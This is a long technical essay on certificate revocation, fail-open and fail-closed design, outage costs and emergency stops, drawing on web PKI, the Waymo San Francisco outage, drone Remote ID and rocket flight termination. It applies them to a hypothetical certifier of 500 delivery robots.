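Live queries failed mainly because browsers didn't require an answer. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers generally proceed with a connection when the status server is unreachable. The security engineer Adam Langley, on his blog ImperialViolet (2012), compared such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who has stolen a website's key usually needs control of the victim's connection to use it, and that control also allows the attacker to block the query. The checks were also slow. Langley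 gave a median of about 300 milliseconds for a successful query and a mean of nearly a second.

In March 2017, in a thread titled *Certificate lifetimes* on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, Kirk Hall asked browser makers to turn fail-open checks back on. He argued that even if 10 percent of queries went unanswered, warnings from the other 90 percent would make users much safer. The reply quoted Langley's comparison of such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

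Who is right depends on whether the person using the withdrawn certificate can block the query. Somebody who runs a fake wireless network in a café can block it, but an operator who keeps sending out robots whose certificates have been withdrawn usually doesn't control the building's network. A check that worked nine times out of ten would therefore stop most of that operator's deliveries. The seat-belt comparison is fairer for a thief with a radio jammer, who can block the query.

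Stapling removes the delay, but Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, observed that an attacker can still suppress the answer. Engineers devised Must-Staple to fix this. It is a mark in the certificate that tells browsers to refuse the connection unless the server supplies a status proof. ISRG's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that Must-Staple never won wide browser support, and that popular web servers handled stapling in ways that risked taking sites offline. A robot certifier would have an easier time than browser makers, who had to deal with millions of existing sites that supplied no status proof. The certifier could require one from the first day, before any robot or lift was in service.

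Google's Chrome browser instead sent users' machines a compact list of revoked certificates in advance. ImperialViolet (2014) explained that Langley and his colleagues had hoped to list only important revocations and leave out administrative ones, where nobody suspected a stolen key. Certifiers mostly did not separate the two, and critics attacked Chrome for the many revocations its list omitted. A robot certifier should therefore record its reason for each withdrawal. A lift owner with room for only part of a list would want to know whether a robot lost its certificate because of its brakes or because its operator had changed company name.

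Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority run by ISRG, shut down OCSP, its service for live queries, on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason and also cited the effort of running the service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. ISRG reassured people whose software still made such queries that most of it would fail open and so keep working. Software that fails open accepts a certificate when it gets no answer, so many of those queries had provided little protection.

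The wider rules had already moved in the same direction. In *SC-63*, a proposal from Google's Chrome Root Program, Dickson and Clements called for making live status services optional for certificate authorities, and the CA/Browser Forum's current rules make them optional. Certificate authorities must still publish revocation lists. They must issue a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation, and at least every four or seven days even if nothing has changed, depending on whether all their certificates also support live queries.

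### Shorter lives for web certificates

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum also voted to shorten the maximum life of web certificates. It fell from 398 days to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none opposed. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also supported the change.

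The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts as they were when it was issued, and becomes less reliable with time. It also calls certificate status services inadequate at the scale of the internet, partly because they require several parties to act. Certificate authorities don't always revoke certificates on time, even when everyone knows which ones must be revoked. An expiry date needs no further action from the certifier, and relying parties enforce it far more reliably than they enforce revocation.

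Web certificates can outlast the facts they certify. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) followed 675,000 certificates that remained valid after their website names' registrations had ended. Servers were still presenting some of them. Somebody had re-registered the names behind about 33,000, and servers were still using some of those certificates after the names had new owners. The study identified an opportunity for impersonation but left to later work the question of whether anyone had exploited it. A certifier of robots would face a similar problem if an operator sold 50 robots to a company with poorer maintenance. The robots' certificates would remain technically valid until they expired or the certifier heard of the sale and withdrew them.

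Shorter certificate lives also make withdrawal lists shorter, because a certifier has to keep each entry only until the certificate would have expired. If a certifier withdraws 10,000 one-year certificates a year, spread evenly over their lives, each entry stays on the list for six months on average, so the list has about 5,000 entries. With 47-day certificates and the same number of withdrawals, it has about 640.

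TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, abstained from the vote. In a statement reproduced by the security researcher Scott Helme, it accepted that shorter certificate lifetimes reduce risk but called the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". TWCA saw no way to show users how much danger a 100-day lifetime would pose, and it warned that some sites might fail to automate their renewals and give up encryption. The objection has some force because the ballot contains no estimate of the harm that the last step would prevent. A robot certifier could cause the same problem by demanding monthly renewals. Small operators with nobody to manage the renewals might then serve only buildings that don't check certificates.

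Let's Encrypt has gone further than the schedule requires. Its certificates last 90 days by default, and its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* promises a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. In January 2026 it made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) presented these as a way to rely less on revocation, which he described as unreliable. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, certificate authorities don't have to support revocation for such short-lived certificates.

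Even 160 hours is a long time for a robot that can't detect glass to stay certified, and 47 days is much worse. An hourly withdrawal list with a one-day freshness limit would limit the building's exposure to 24 hours, so a robot certifier that adopted the web's new lifetimes would still need a list. The expiry date would mainly help when the certifier forgot to publish a withdrawal or wasn't told about a change.

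A new expiry date also doesn't make the evidence behind a certificate any newer. The same ballot reduces how long a certificate authority may reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls a website's name, from 398 days to 10 by 2029. If the robot certifier renewed certificates every night based on a braking test from last October, a certificate issued a few hours ago might rely on evidence that is eleven months old. The certificate should therefore state the date of the test as well as its own.

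### Live queries and surveillance

The certifier learns from every live query which certificate somebody is checking, when, and from which network address. Aas called this a considerable risk to privacy on the web, where a certificate authority could see which sites a visitor at a given address was opening. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep these records, but it could have kept them by accident, and a government could have forced it to collect them.

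People who design digital identity cards had the same argument in 2025. On 2 June, more than 80 organisations and experts published a statement called "No Phone Home", which opposes identity systems that contact the issuer whenever someone uses them. *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* (2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that a person can show a plastic driving licence to a barman without the government finding out. If the licence phones home, the government could learn where, when and to whom people show it. The paper also warns that an abusive government could block people from using their licences for some or all purposes.

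Commsrisk's *Experts and NGOs Back ‘No Phone Home’ Campaign Against Digital ID* reproduces the statement's opening paragraph, which objects to the capability even when nobody uses it, because "it will eventually be used". The paragraph offers no evidence for this prediction. Supporters can answer that an issuer may abandon its promises in an emergency or after a change of government, whereas equipment can stay in place for decades.

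The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* counts any direct contact between the checker and the issuer as phoning home, including a check for revocation, however well the system anonymises the request. It adds that working systems already handle revocation without such contact. Blockchain Commons quotes an email to a standards group in which Manu Sporny warned that people might mistake fetching a status list for phoning home, and said that fetching a list was nowhere near as serious. The distinction makes sense. A lift controller that downloads the whole list every hour reveals that the building has a lift. If it downloaded the list only when a robot arrived, it would also reveal the times of deliveries, and if the certifier kept a separate list for each operator, it would reveal whose robots they were.

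Looker (2025), replying to Sporny, supported the statement's general message but thought some of the discussion misrepresented how mobile driving licences built to the international standard work. The standard has one mode that works entirely offline and another in which the checker contacts a server. The association of American licensing authorities has banned the server mode nationwide. DIF welcomed the ban but wants the standard itself to drop the mode, because an authority that had only switched it off could switch it on again.

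A certifier that answered live queries from lifts could work out how often robots delivered packages to an abortion clinic or a law firm. It would also know each operator's busiest buildings, which a rival operator might pay to learn. Live queries would also let the certifier treat buildings differently. It could answer "revoked" to one office block and "good" to the block next door, and neither building's manager would know. With a published list, the managers could compare their copies, and different lists with the same date and valid signatures would prove that the certifier had been inconsistent. The power to refuse each use separately comes closer to a control channel than anything a certifier can do with a list, though it still isn't one.

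### Certificates that change with the evidence

Fast announcements help only after the certifier knows something is wrong. If it tests the robots once a year and an update in November leaves them unable to detect glass, it might not find out until the following October. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) described a related problem in software. Certifiers traditionally expected to examine a finished system and its documents, but engineers were increasingly settling the final configuration during installation or while the system ran, and adaptive systems changed their own functions. Rushby proposed moving part of certification to those later stages. The certifier would approve an explicit argument linking safety goals to evidence, and automatic checks on the running system would supply some of that evidence.

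Dynamic certification extends the idea to the conditions of use. The certifier first approves a system for a few tasks and places, then widens or narrows the approval as it learns more. Delivery robots might start on an industrial estate, move to quiet streets after some months without serious trouble, and then, after a bad update, lose permission for streets with glass bus shelters.

All this requires evidence from the fleet, but the certifier doesn't need to send anything to the robots. Each robot can sign a daily record of its software version, collisions and emergency stops, and the operator can copy the records to a server that the certifier reads. For stronger assurance, the operator can send them through a data diode, which is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. If the certifier then narrows the conditions of use, it publishes a new certificate and adds the old one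 to its withdrawal list. The operator downloads the new certificate and loads it onto the robot as a document that lifts and other relying parties can read. The certifier still cannot control the robot unless the maker has built it to obey the certificate.

Pooling data from the whole fleet makes rare faults visible. Suppose each of the 500 robots travels 20 kilometres a day and the fleet normally has one serious collision per 100,000 kilometres. A single robot would take almost 14 years to cover that distance, but the fleet covers it in ten days. If the bad update raises the rate to one collision per 5,000 kilometres, the fleet will have about two a day. A certifier that opened an inquiry after any day with at least two collisions would have roughly a 60 percent chance of doing so on the first day and more than 80 percent within two days. Chance alone would also trigger this rule once or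 twice a year in a healthy fleet, so it would be a reasonable basis for an inquiry but a poor one for automatically withdrawing 500 certificates.

During the inquiry, the certifier might want to suspend the certificates. The web's rules do not allow certificate authorities to list a certificate as suspended, but a robot certifier could reasonably do so, because it may need several days to examine a fault. The freshness limit can then also inconvenience the operator, because a lift that has lost its connection may keep refusing the robots for up to a day after the suspension ends.

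With a one-way link, a certifier that sees something odd can't question the robot directly. It has to ask the operator, who may be slow or leave out the worst details. Numbering the signed records would expose missing ones, and the scheme's rules could treat a gap of more than two days as grounds for withdrawal. These measures still wouldn't reveal a hazard that the robots never recorded.

Continuous evidence can also bring back the surveillance that published lists avoid. Detailed records of a robot's movements would show the certifier every address it visited, including those with no lift. Daily totals of distance, collisions and emergency stops reveal much less, but a dishonest operator could falsify them more easily unless the robots signed them. The operator could keep the detailed records, and each month the certifier could check those of ten randomly chosen robots against the totals.

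## Keeping the system running when the certifier cannot be reached

The certifier's servers will eventually fail while 500 robots are out making deliveries. The robots' designer has to decide in advance whether they keep driving when this happens, and each building's owner has to decide whether the lift will still take them. A city could sensibly have robots that fail open, meaning they keep driving, and lifts that fail closed, meaning they refuse robots, because a robot that stops may be in the middle of a road, while one refused by a lift is left in the lobby. People often merge the two decisions because engineers describe both as a choice between fail-open and fail-closed.

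An outage affects the robot's driving only if the robot has a built-in check and needs a recent confirmation from the certifier before it will move.

### What an outage costs the fleet

When a check goes unanswered, a robot can keep driving (fail-open), stop at once (fail-closed), or use a grace period, in which it keeps driving for a fixed time after its last successful check and then stops.

A certifier that is reachable 99.9 percent of the time is still unreachable for 0.001 × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 hours, a year. If the 500 robots work round the clock and fail closed, they lose 500 × 8.76, or 4,380, robot-hours a year. At $100 a day per robot, that is $18,250 of lost income.

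An outage at the certifier also stops all 500 robots at once. If each robot instead had a part that broke down for 8.76 hours a year, the fleet would lose the same 4,380 robot-hours, but at different times. On average half a robot would be out of action, and more than five would be out together for only about seven minutes a year.

The certifier's availability figure also understates downtime, because the robot needs a working mobile connection to reach the certifier. If that connection is available 99.5 percent of the time and fails independently of the certifier, both are available 0.999 × 0.995, or about 99.4 percent, of the time. Each fail-closed robot then loses about 52.5 hours a year, six times as many as from certifier outages alone.

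A grace period helps if it is longer than most outages. For an outage of D hours and a grace period of G hours, each robot is stopped for D − G hours, or not at all if G is at least D. (This assumes that the robot completed a check just before the outage began. If it checks once an hour, up to an hour of the grace period may already have gone.) The benefit therefore depends on how the 8.76 hours are spread over the year:

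| Outages in the year | Robot-hours lost with no grace period | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 8.76 hours | 4,380 | 3,880 | 2,380 | 0 |
| One of 4.76 hours and eight of 30 minutes | 4,380 | 1,880 | 380 | 0 |
| Fifty-two of about ten minutes | 4,380 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grace period can delay a stop, and the cost of that delay depends on how the certifier stops a robot. Suppose that once a year a bad update leaves the fleet having two serious collisions a day, each doing $20,000 of harm. If the certifier can only withhold its confirmation, the robots cannot distinguish a withdrawal from an outage, so they keep going for the full twelve hours and have, on average, one more collision. The $20,000 of harm is more than the $18,250 that the grace period saved.

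If the certifier can instead send a signed withdrawal notice that stops the robots on receipt, the grace period delays the stop only when the bad update coincides with an outage. If the two are unrelated, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, and the average cost is less than $20 a year. A designer who wants a long grace period should therefore make sure the robots can distinguish a withdrawal from a failed connection.

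However, outages and withdrawals are sometimes related. An operator that disconnected the receiver, or a saboteur who jammed it, would keep the system running for the full twelve hours every time. A one-day grace period might be reasonable for delivery robots run by an operator with a good record, but an hour could be too long for a machine that sprays pesticide near a reservoir.

### When a trust check stops working software

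Firefox add-ons are programs, many by outside developers, that add features to the browser. Firefox has refused unsigned add-ons since 2015, because malicious ones had become a serious problem. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), each add-on has its own certificate, but nearly all of them relied on a single intermediate certificate, which did the same job as the robot certifier's working key. The intermediate certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019. Most of the 15,000 or more add-ons stopped working, although nobody had attacked anything and the add-ons had not changed.

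Saint-Andre and Miller wrote in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019) that the failure affected millions of users. They found that the staff who ran the signing servers knew the certificate was about to expire and had already generated a replacement, but had reason to believe that Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. Firefox did ignore them on the add-ons' own certificates, but not on the intermediate one. Nobody had compared the teams' assumptions, and Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) says that the test plan didn't cover expired certificates or how the browser would behave on future dates.

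Mozilla fixed the problem by issuing a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so that existing signatures still matched. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where the company keeps its root key offline, and false starts each took an hour or two of testing. Mozilla began sending out the fix less than nine hours after it noticed the problem, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours after that. Robots with a twelve-hour grace period would have stopped before a repair that slow reached most of them.

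Each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a time that varied from user to user, so Mozilla was able to send out an instruction to skip the check before everybody had lost their add-ons. The damage would have been worse if every copy had checked at the same moment. If all 500 robots checked in on the hour, their operator would not have a few early failures to warn it before the rest failed.

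Apple's failure on 12 November 2020 is closer to the case of an unreachable certifier. When a user opens an app, a Mac may check with an Apple server whether the company has revoked the developer's certificate. That afternoon the server stopped responding, and apps from other companies took minutes to open or did not open. The outage lasted about half an hour according to Lawler (2020), in *Apple’s Gatekeeper Issues Might Have Slowed Down Your Mac Earlier*, and about an hour according to The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020).

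According to the technology blog Daring Fireball (2020), Apple had designed this check to fail open, so a Mac with no network connection would open the app anyway. But Apple had apparently not allowed for a server that the Mac could reach but that did not reply, and the Mac kept waiting. AppleInsider reported that the developer Jeff Johnson got his apps working again by blocking the connection, and that disconnecting from the internet also worked. A fail-open robot or lift could hang in the same way unless its designer sets a short time limit, perhaps two seconds, after which it carries on as if it had no connection.

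Apple promised several changes over the following year, including strong protections against server failure and a setting that would let users opt out, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020). In March 2023 The Eclectic Light Company was still waiting for the opt-out. EFF, a digital rights group, explained that Apple had not turned the check off in the meantime because the check lets the company keep malware from opening on people's machines by revoking the developer's certificate.

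Logitech, which makes mice and keyboards, had a similar failure in January 2026. PC Gamer reported that Logitech's Mac apps, Options+ and G HUB, relied on a certificate that dated from January 2021 and expired on 6 January. The apps stopped working, and users lost their custom buttons and scrolling. Some press reports implied that macOS had blocked the apps, but *Logitech Certificate Expiration Breaks App* quotes a correction saying that macOS lets apps with expired certificates run and that Logitech had added its own check.

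The expired certificate also disabled the apps' built-in updater, so Logitech had to ask users to download and install a patch themselves (Logitech, 2026). Logitech's incident log marks the incident as resolved on 11 January. Mozilla had narrowly avoided this problem because its repair was an add-on that staff could sign with the new certificate. If the robots' software updates depend on the same check that has stopped them, a technician will have to visit all 500.

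During Logitech's failure, the mice and keyboards went back to their default settings, so people could still move a pointer and type. That fallback is worth copying, and a robot maker could let a failed check disable optional functions, such as carrying heavy loads, but leave the robot able to drive home.

The Firefox and Logitech failures did not involve a server outage, so a certifier's 99.9 percent availability figure would not have included them. Designers who count only the 8.76 hours of downtime a year that this figure allows miss a kind of failure that can last much longer. But the harm in all three cases was mostly inconvenience, plus some lost data for a few Firefox users. The accounts include no estimate of how much malicious software the same checks blocked, so they are better evidence for testing such checks carefully than for removing them.

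### Cars waiting for an answer in San Francisco

Software that refuses to run usually does no physical harm, but a car that stops can. In San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped when one of the company's own services did not respond in time, as a fail-closed robot would if it could not reach its certifier. No certifier ran that service, and none of the accounts mentions a certificate check.

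On 20 December a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

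Waymo later told a hearing at City Hall that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that the company had more than 2,500 cars, which is about 36 per helper. That ratio works only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose the delivery fleet has five helpers who each take two minutes per request, so together they can handle 150 requests an hour. If a power cut causes all 500 robots to request help within a few minutes, the last one will wait more than three hours.

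The city received 63 reports of cars stopped in junctions. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) quotes the mayor's 5.46 p.m. text telling Waymo's chief executive that one car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park. At 8.24 p.m. the chief executive told the mayor that all locations were clear. City officials had struggled to reach the company, and the local transportation authority, SFCTA, noted that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

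A failed mobile network may have contributed. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when 5G service went down, and Axios also mentioned the loss of cellular networks in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention a lost connection. Both explanations could be true, and a stopped car can block a fire engine in either case.

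Experts disagreed about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University saw no fault in the cars' software and called the incident an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's own fix was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

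Backup staff would help in an ordinary emergency, but a very large one could overwhelm them too, so the machine needs a way to stop safely that doesn't depend on anyone answering. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", its term for a safe state, should include a minimum standard. He wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that cars stopping in junctions and live traffic lanes showed why such a standard was necessary.

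For the delivery robots, this means that a robot should never halt on the spot when its grace period ends. It should finish crossing the road and then drive to a parking place already on its map, or back to the depot if it has enough charge. The operator could also vary the grace period, so that it ends after ten hours for some robots and fourteen for others. When the connection returns, each robot should wait a random interval of a few minutes before checking in, because 500 simultaneous requests may bring the certifier's server down again.

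Good preparation for one emergency may not cover the next. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Why American drones don't need an internet connection

American regulators once nearly required some drones to have a network connection to fly. The FAA wanted every drone to report its identity and position, a system called Remote ID. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) proposed two versions. A "standard" drone would broadcast the information by radio and, if the internet was available at take-off, also send it to a private service company. A "limited" drone would not broadcast. It would have to send the information over the internet from take-off to landing and stay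 within 400 feet of its control station.

The FAA received about 53,000 comments. The final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped the internet requirement for both versions and required only the radio broadcast. The FAA admitted it had not foreseen many of the difficulties.

Remote areas, where a falling drone is least likely to hit anyone, often have no signal, and a natural disaster can cut off a whole region when rescuers want to fly. Commenters warned that an attack on the service companies could ground hundreds or thousands of drones at once, including those on public safety work. The FAA concluded that a broadcast was less likely to fail widely in an attack or outage. Many people also disliked having a private company store their location, and some objected to paying $30 to $70 a month for another data plan. The estimated net cost of the rule over ten years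 fell from about $582 million to $227 million, partly because of the switch to broadcasting.

The agency's best argument was that an operator can reasonably be expected to fix a drone that stops broadcasting, because its equipment has failed, but may not be responsible for a lost internet connection. A robot certifier could apply the same distinction by requiring a robot to stay in its depot when its signing chip is broken, but not when the certifier's server is down.

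The final rule still contains a fail-closed check, because a standard drone will not take off unless it is broadcasting. But the drone can perform this check with its own equipment before it leaves the ground. Similarly, delivery robots could confirm their certificates each morning before leaving the depot. An outage at that time would prevent some deliveries, but one later in the day would not strand robots already on their routes.

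The companies that wanted network identification also had serious arguments. Amazon and Verizon pointed out that terrain and interference can block a broadcast, and Airmap argued that a network could give the police more information than the public, whereas anybody nearby can pick up a broadcast. According to *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules* (Reichmann, 2021), the drone delivery company Wing opposed the final rule. Supporters of network identification thought that leaving it out created its own privacy problems. The FAA called broadcasting sufficient "for the time being", given the flights it then allowed, and encouraged companies to keep developing networks. Its decision is therefore weaker evidence about drones that fly far beyond their pilots' sight. Remote ID also only identifies a drone and doesn't certify that it is safe, though a robot that presents its certificate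 to a lift over a short-range link can also do so without the internet.

### When the lift's information is too old

If a lift controller's latest withdrawal list is older than the freshness limit, the controller can't verify that a robot's certificate is still valid. The owner has to choose a rule for this case in advance, and the right one depends on how much harm an unsafe robot could do in the building and how much disruption turning away a safe one would cause.

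| What an unsafe robot could do | If refusal costs little | If refusal costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage that somebody can repair | Ask a receptionist, or admit the robot if nobody is there | Admit it and record the visit |
| Serious injury | Refuse | Admit it for a limited time and under restrictions |
| Many deaths or permanent damage | Refuse | Refuse, and have another way of doing the job ready |

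An office block that receives lunches belongs in the top row. A hospital that gets blood samples by robot at night might belong in the middle row on the right. It could let the robot ride in an otherwise empty lift for the next six hours. If the robot carries flammable solvent past the wards, the hospital should refuse it, however urgent the delivery, and keep a porter on call.

A rough calculation can help with the less serious cases. Suppose the certifier withdraws five of the 500 certificates in a typical year. The chance that it has withdrawn a particular robot's certificate in the last two days is then about 1 in 18,000. Even if every such robot did $20,000 of damage in the building, admitting a robot based on a two-day-old list would cost about $1.10 on average. If turning away a delivery costs $10, the owner should keep admitting robots until the list is about 18 days old.

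The calculation that makes a one-day freshness limit seem absurdly strict assumes that the connection failed by chance and that the certifier withdraws certificates one at a time. If someone has cut the building's connection because their robot has just lost its certificate, the chance that the certificate is invalid is close to 100 percent. And if a bad update leads the certifier to withdraw all 500 certificates, every robot at the door is unsafe. The owner can partly allow for deliberate disconnection by finding out who else is affected. A fault that affects only one lift is more suspicious than one that affects every building in the city, which is probably an ordinary outage.

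If 2,000 lifts rely on one certifier and their owners all choose to refuse robots after 24 hours without a list, a long outage will stop deliveries across the city even though every robot can still drive. This is much less dangerous than stopping the robots on the street, because they can go home. A building that needs uninterrupted deliveries could arrange for a guard to admit robots by hand.

### A certifier that closes for good

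A certifier can also go out of business, in which case the outage is permanent. On the day it closes, the robots' certificates will have about six months left on average, if it renewed them evenly through the year, but they will be of little use without new withdrawal lists. Lifts with a one-day freshness limit will refuse all 500 robots by the next day. Fail-closed robots with a twelve-hour grace period will stop even sooner, and waiting will not restart them. Fail-open lifts and robots will keep operating, but nobody will be able to withdraw the certificates.

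The certifier can prevent most of this if it plans while it still has money and staff. It could sign a final list that relying parties may use for, say, 90 days. At five withdrawals a year, about one robot would keep a certificate it should have lost in that time. Another certifier that can inspect ten robots a working day would need 50 working days, or about ten weeks, to examine the fleet and issue new certificates.

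It would be safer for the other certifier to take over the withdrawal list immediately and inspect the robots later. To allow this, the lift controllers need its public key as a second trust anchor from the start, and a rule that lets it withdraw the first certifier's certificates. The other certifier would also need the test records, which the first could deposit every month with a lawyer or a public authority. Operators could pay into a fund to cover the handover, including the small cost of publishing a signed list.

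None of this works if the certifier closes because people can no longer trust its certificates, as happened to DigiNotar. Another company could safely have taken over DigiNotar's customers, but not its certificates. The new certifier has to certify the robots again, and the public authority may have to decide which ones can keep working in the meantime.

A certifier that is closing down should also destroy its private signing key, in front of witnesses, as soon as it has signed its last list. Whoever winds up a bankrupt company usually tries to sell its assets to pay its debts, and a buyer who got the key with the office computers could certify anything.

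The certifier has even more reason to destroy a key that controls the robots, because a thief could use it to demand a ransom. But if the robots need regular messages signed with that key to move, destroying it will stop them permanently. To prevent this, the maker would first have to give all 500 robots a new key to trust or remove the check from their software. If the robots accept such a change only with the certifier's signature, someone at the certifier has to sign it before the staff leave.

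## Deciding who stops a system that loses its certificate

A certifier with no control channel can't stop a robot, but other parties can. The operator can recall its fleet. A monitor inside the robot can block a dangerous movement. Building owners and others who rely on the certificate can turn the robot away, and a city or a court can order it off the street. A designer who gives the certifier no control channel still has to decide which of these parties will act when a robot loses its certificate, and how soon.

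| Who stops the system | Speed | Information | Who answers for a mistake | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | About a minute, once it decides to act | Live data from its own fleet | The operator, under its contract and the law | Delays, because stopping costs it money |
| On-board monitor | A fraction of a second | Its sensors and the rules it came with | The maker, and whoever approved the rules | Misses a hazard that nobody listed, or stops for a false reading |
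| Relying party | At its next check | The certificate and its status | The owner who chose the rule | Has no effect where nobody checks |
| Public authority | Hours to weeks | Reports from the public, the operator and the certifier | The authority, in court | Acts late or on incomplete facts |

### What the operator has to promise

The operator should normally act first, because it already has a link to every robot and knows where each one is. But losing a certificate doesn't by itself oblige the operator to use that link, so the scheme's contract has to specify what happens to the robots.

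The contract for the 500 delivery robots could require the operator to keep somebody on duty day and night, acknowledge a notice within 15 minutes and have every robot parked in its safe state within two hours. Those deadlines suit a dangerous fault, but thirty days would be more reasonable if the operator had merely filed a maintenance report late. Mozilla's policy now imposes a similar requirement on web certifiers, whose customer agreements must explicitly require cooperation with revocation deadlines, according to Wilson (2025) in *March 2025 Mozilla News*.

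The operator also needs a reason to keep its promise when the fleet is earning $50,000 a day. A deposit works faster than a fine. Suppose the operator lodges $1 million with a bank and forfeits $100,000 for each day it keeps running the fleet after it should have stopped. It then makes a net loss of $50,000 a day, and the deposit lasts ten days. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce contractual penalties that greatly exceed the actual loss, so the city might have to write the deposit into its own rules.

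### Rockets that end their own flights

Rocket launches show how an authority can approve a stop in advance and then let the machine carry it out. A rocket could veer off course and fall on a town, so it carries a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or destroys the vehicle. Traditionally, an officer on the ground watches the tracking data and sends the command by radio. *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* puts the human reaction time at 3 to 5 seconds. A rocket moving at 2 kilometres a second would travel 6 to 10 kilometres in that time.

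An autonomous system makes the decision on board, by comparing live flight data with rules engineers wrote before launch. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that the US Space Force governs these systems on American rockets without a crew, and that it had approved only one. The authority does its work before lift-off, when it accepts the hardware and the rules. Supervising a launch also takes less equipment with an autonomous system. General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the Space Force unit in charge of the Florida launch range, estimated that a launch involves about 16 range systems if termination is commanded from the ground and about five if it is autonomous, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*.

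Rocket Lab, a launch company, lost a healthy rocket in May 2017 because the decision to end its flight depended on ground equipment. Its first Electron was four minutes into its flight and 224 kilometres up when a contractor's misconfigured tracking equipment briefly lost contact with it. Safety officials followed standard procedure and ended the flight, although the company's own data showed the rocket on course, as SpaceNews reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) adds that the Electron carried the means to shut down its engines. But people on the ground decided when to use them, and they relied on a connection that a monitor on the rocket would not have needed.

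SpaceX's Starship had the opposite problem in April 2023. The rocket left its planned path and its autonomous system correctly issued a destruct command, but the vehicle broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to a letter from the FAA (2023). Elon Musk publicly put the delay at about 40 seconds, as reported in BusinessLIVE's *SpaceX Starship probe in US ends with 63 regulatory fixes* (2023), and at nearly a minute, as reported in Fortune (2023). The equipment that had to carry out the command was too slow, so whoever approves a robot's monitor should test the brakes and the motor cut-out along with the software.

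The authority also has to decide whether a broken monitor should stop the system or let it keep running. NASA explains that on an uncrewed rocket, designers mainly guard against a failure to destroy the vehicle, so many internal errors may end the flight. On a crewed rocket, no single fault may trigger destruction, and designers also have to allow time for the crew to escape and consider whether a person should be able to override the system. A delivery robot waiting at a kerb resembles the uncrewed rocket, because a needless stop there does little harm. It is closer to the crewed rocket in the middle of a crossing, where a needless stop could do more harm.

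### A monitor small enough to check

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes an on-board monitor for driverless cars. The name is misleading here, because in this design a "certificate" is a bundle of evidence for a single action, and no outside body can command the car to stop.

They start from the premise that a good monitor needs three properties that are hard to combine. It must be simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, intervene when there is danger, and not intervene otherwise. In snow, for example, a simple monitor will brake for snowflakes if it is cautious and may ignore a motorcycle if it isn't. Software that can distinguish the two is too complicated to prove correct.

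Jackson and colleagues leave the hard part to the car's main computer and have the monitor check the answer. The computer proposes an action, such as driving on, and supports it with selected readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The sensor signs its readings, so the computer can choose among them but can't invent any. The monitor then tests three things:

- Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
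- The points reach across the full width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are too small for an obstacle above a set size to fit through.

If the evidence fails a test, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one. The third test stops the computer from hiding an obstacle by leaving out the points that hit it, because the omission leaves a gap.

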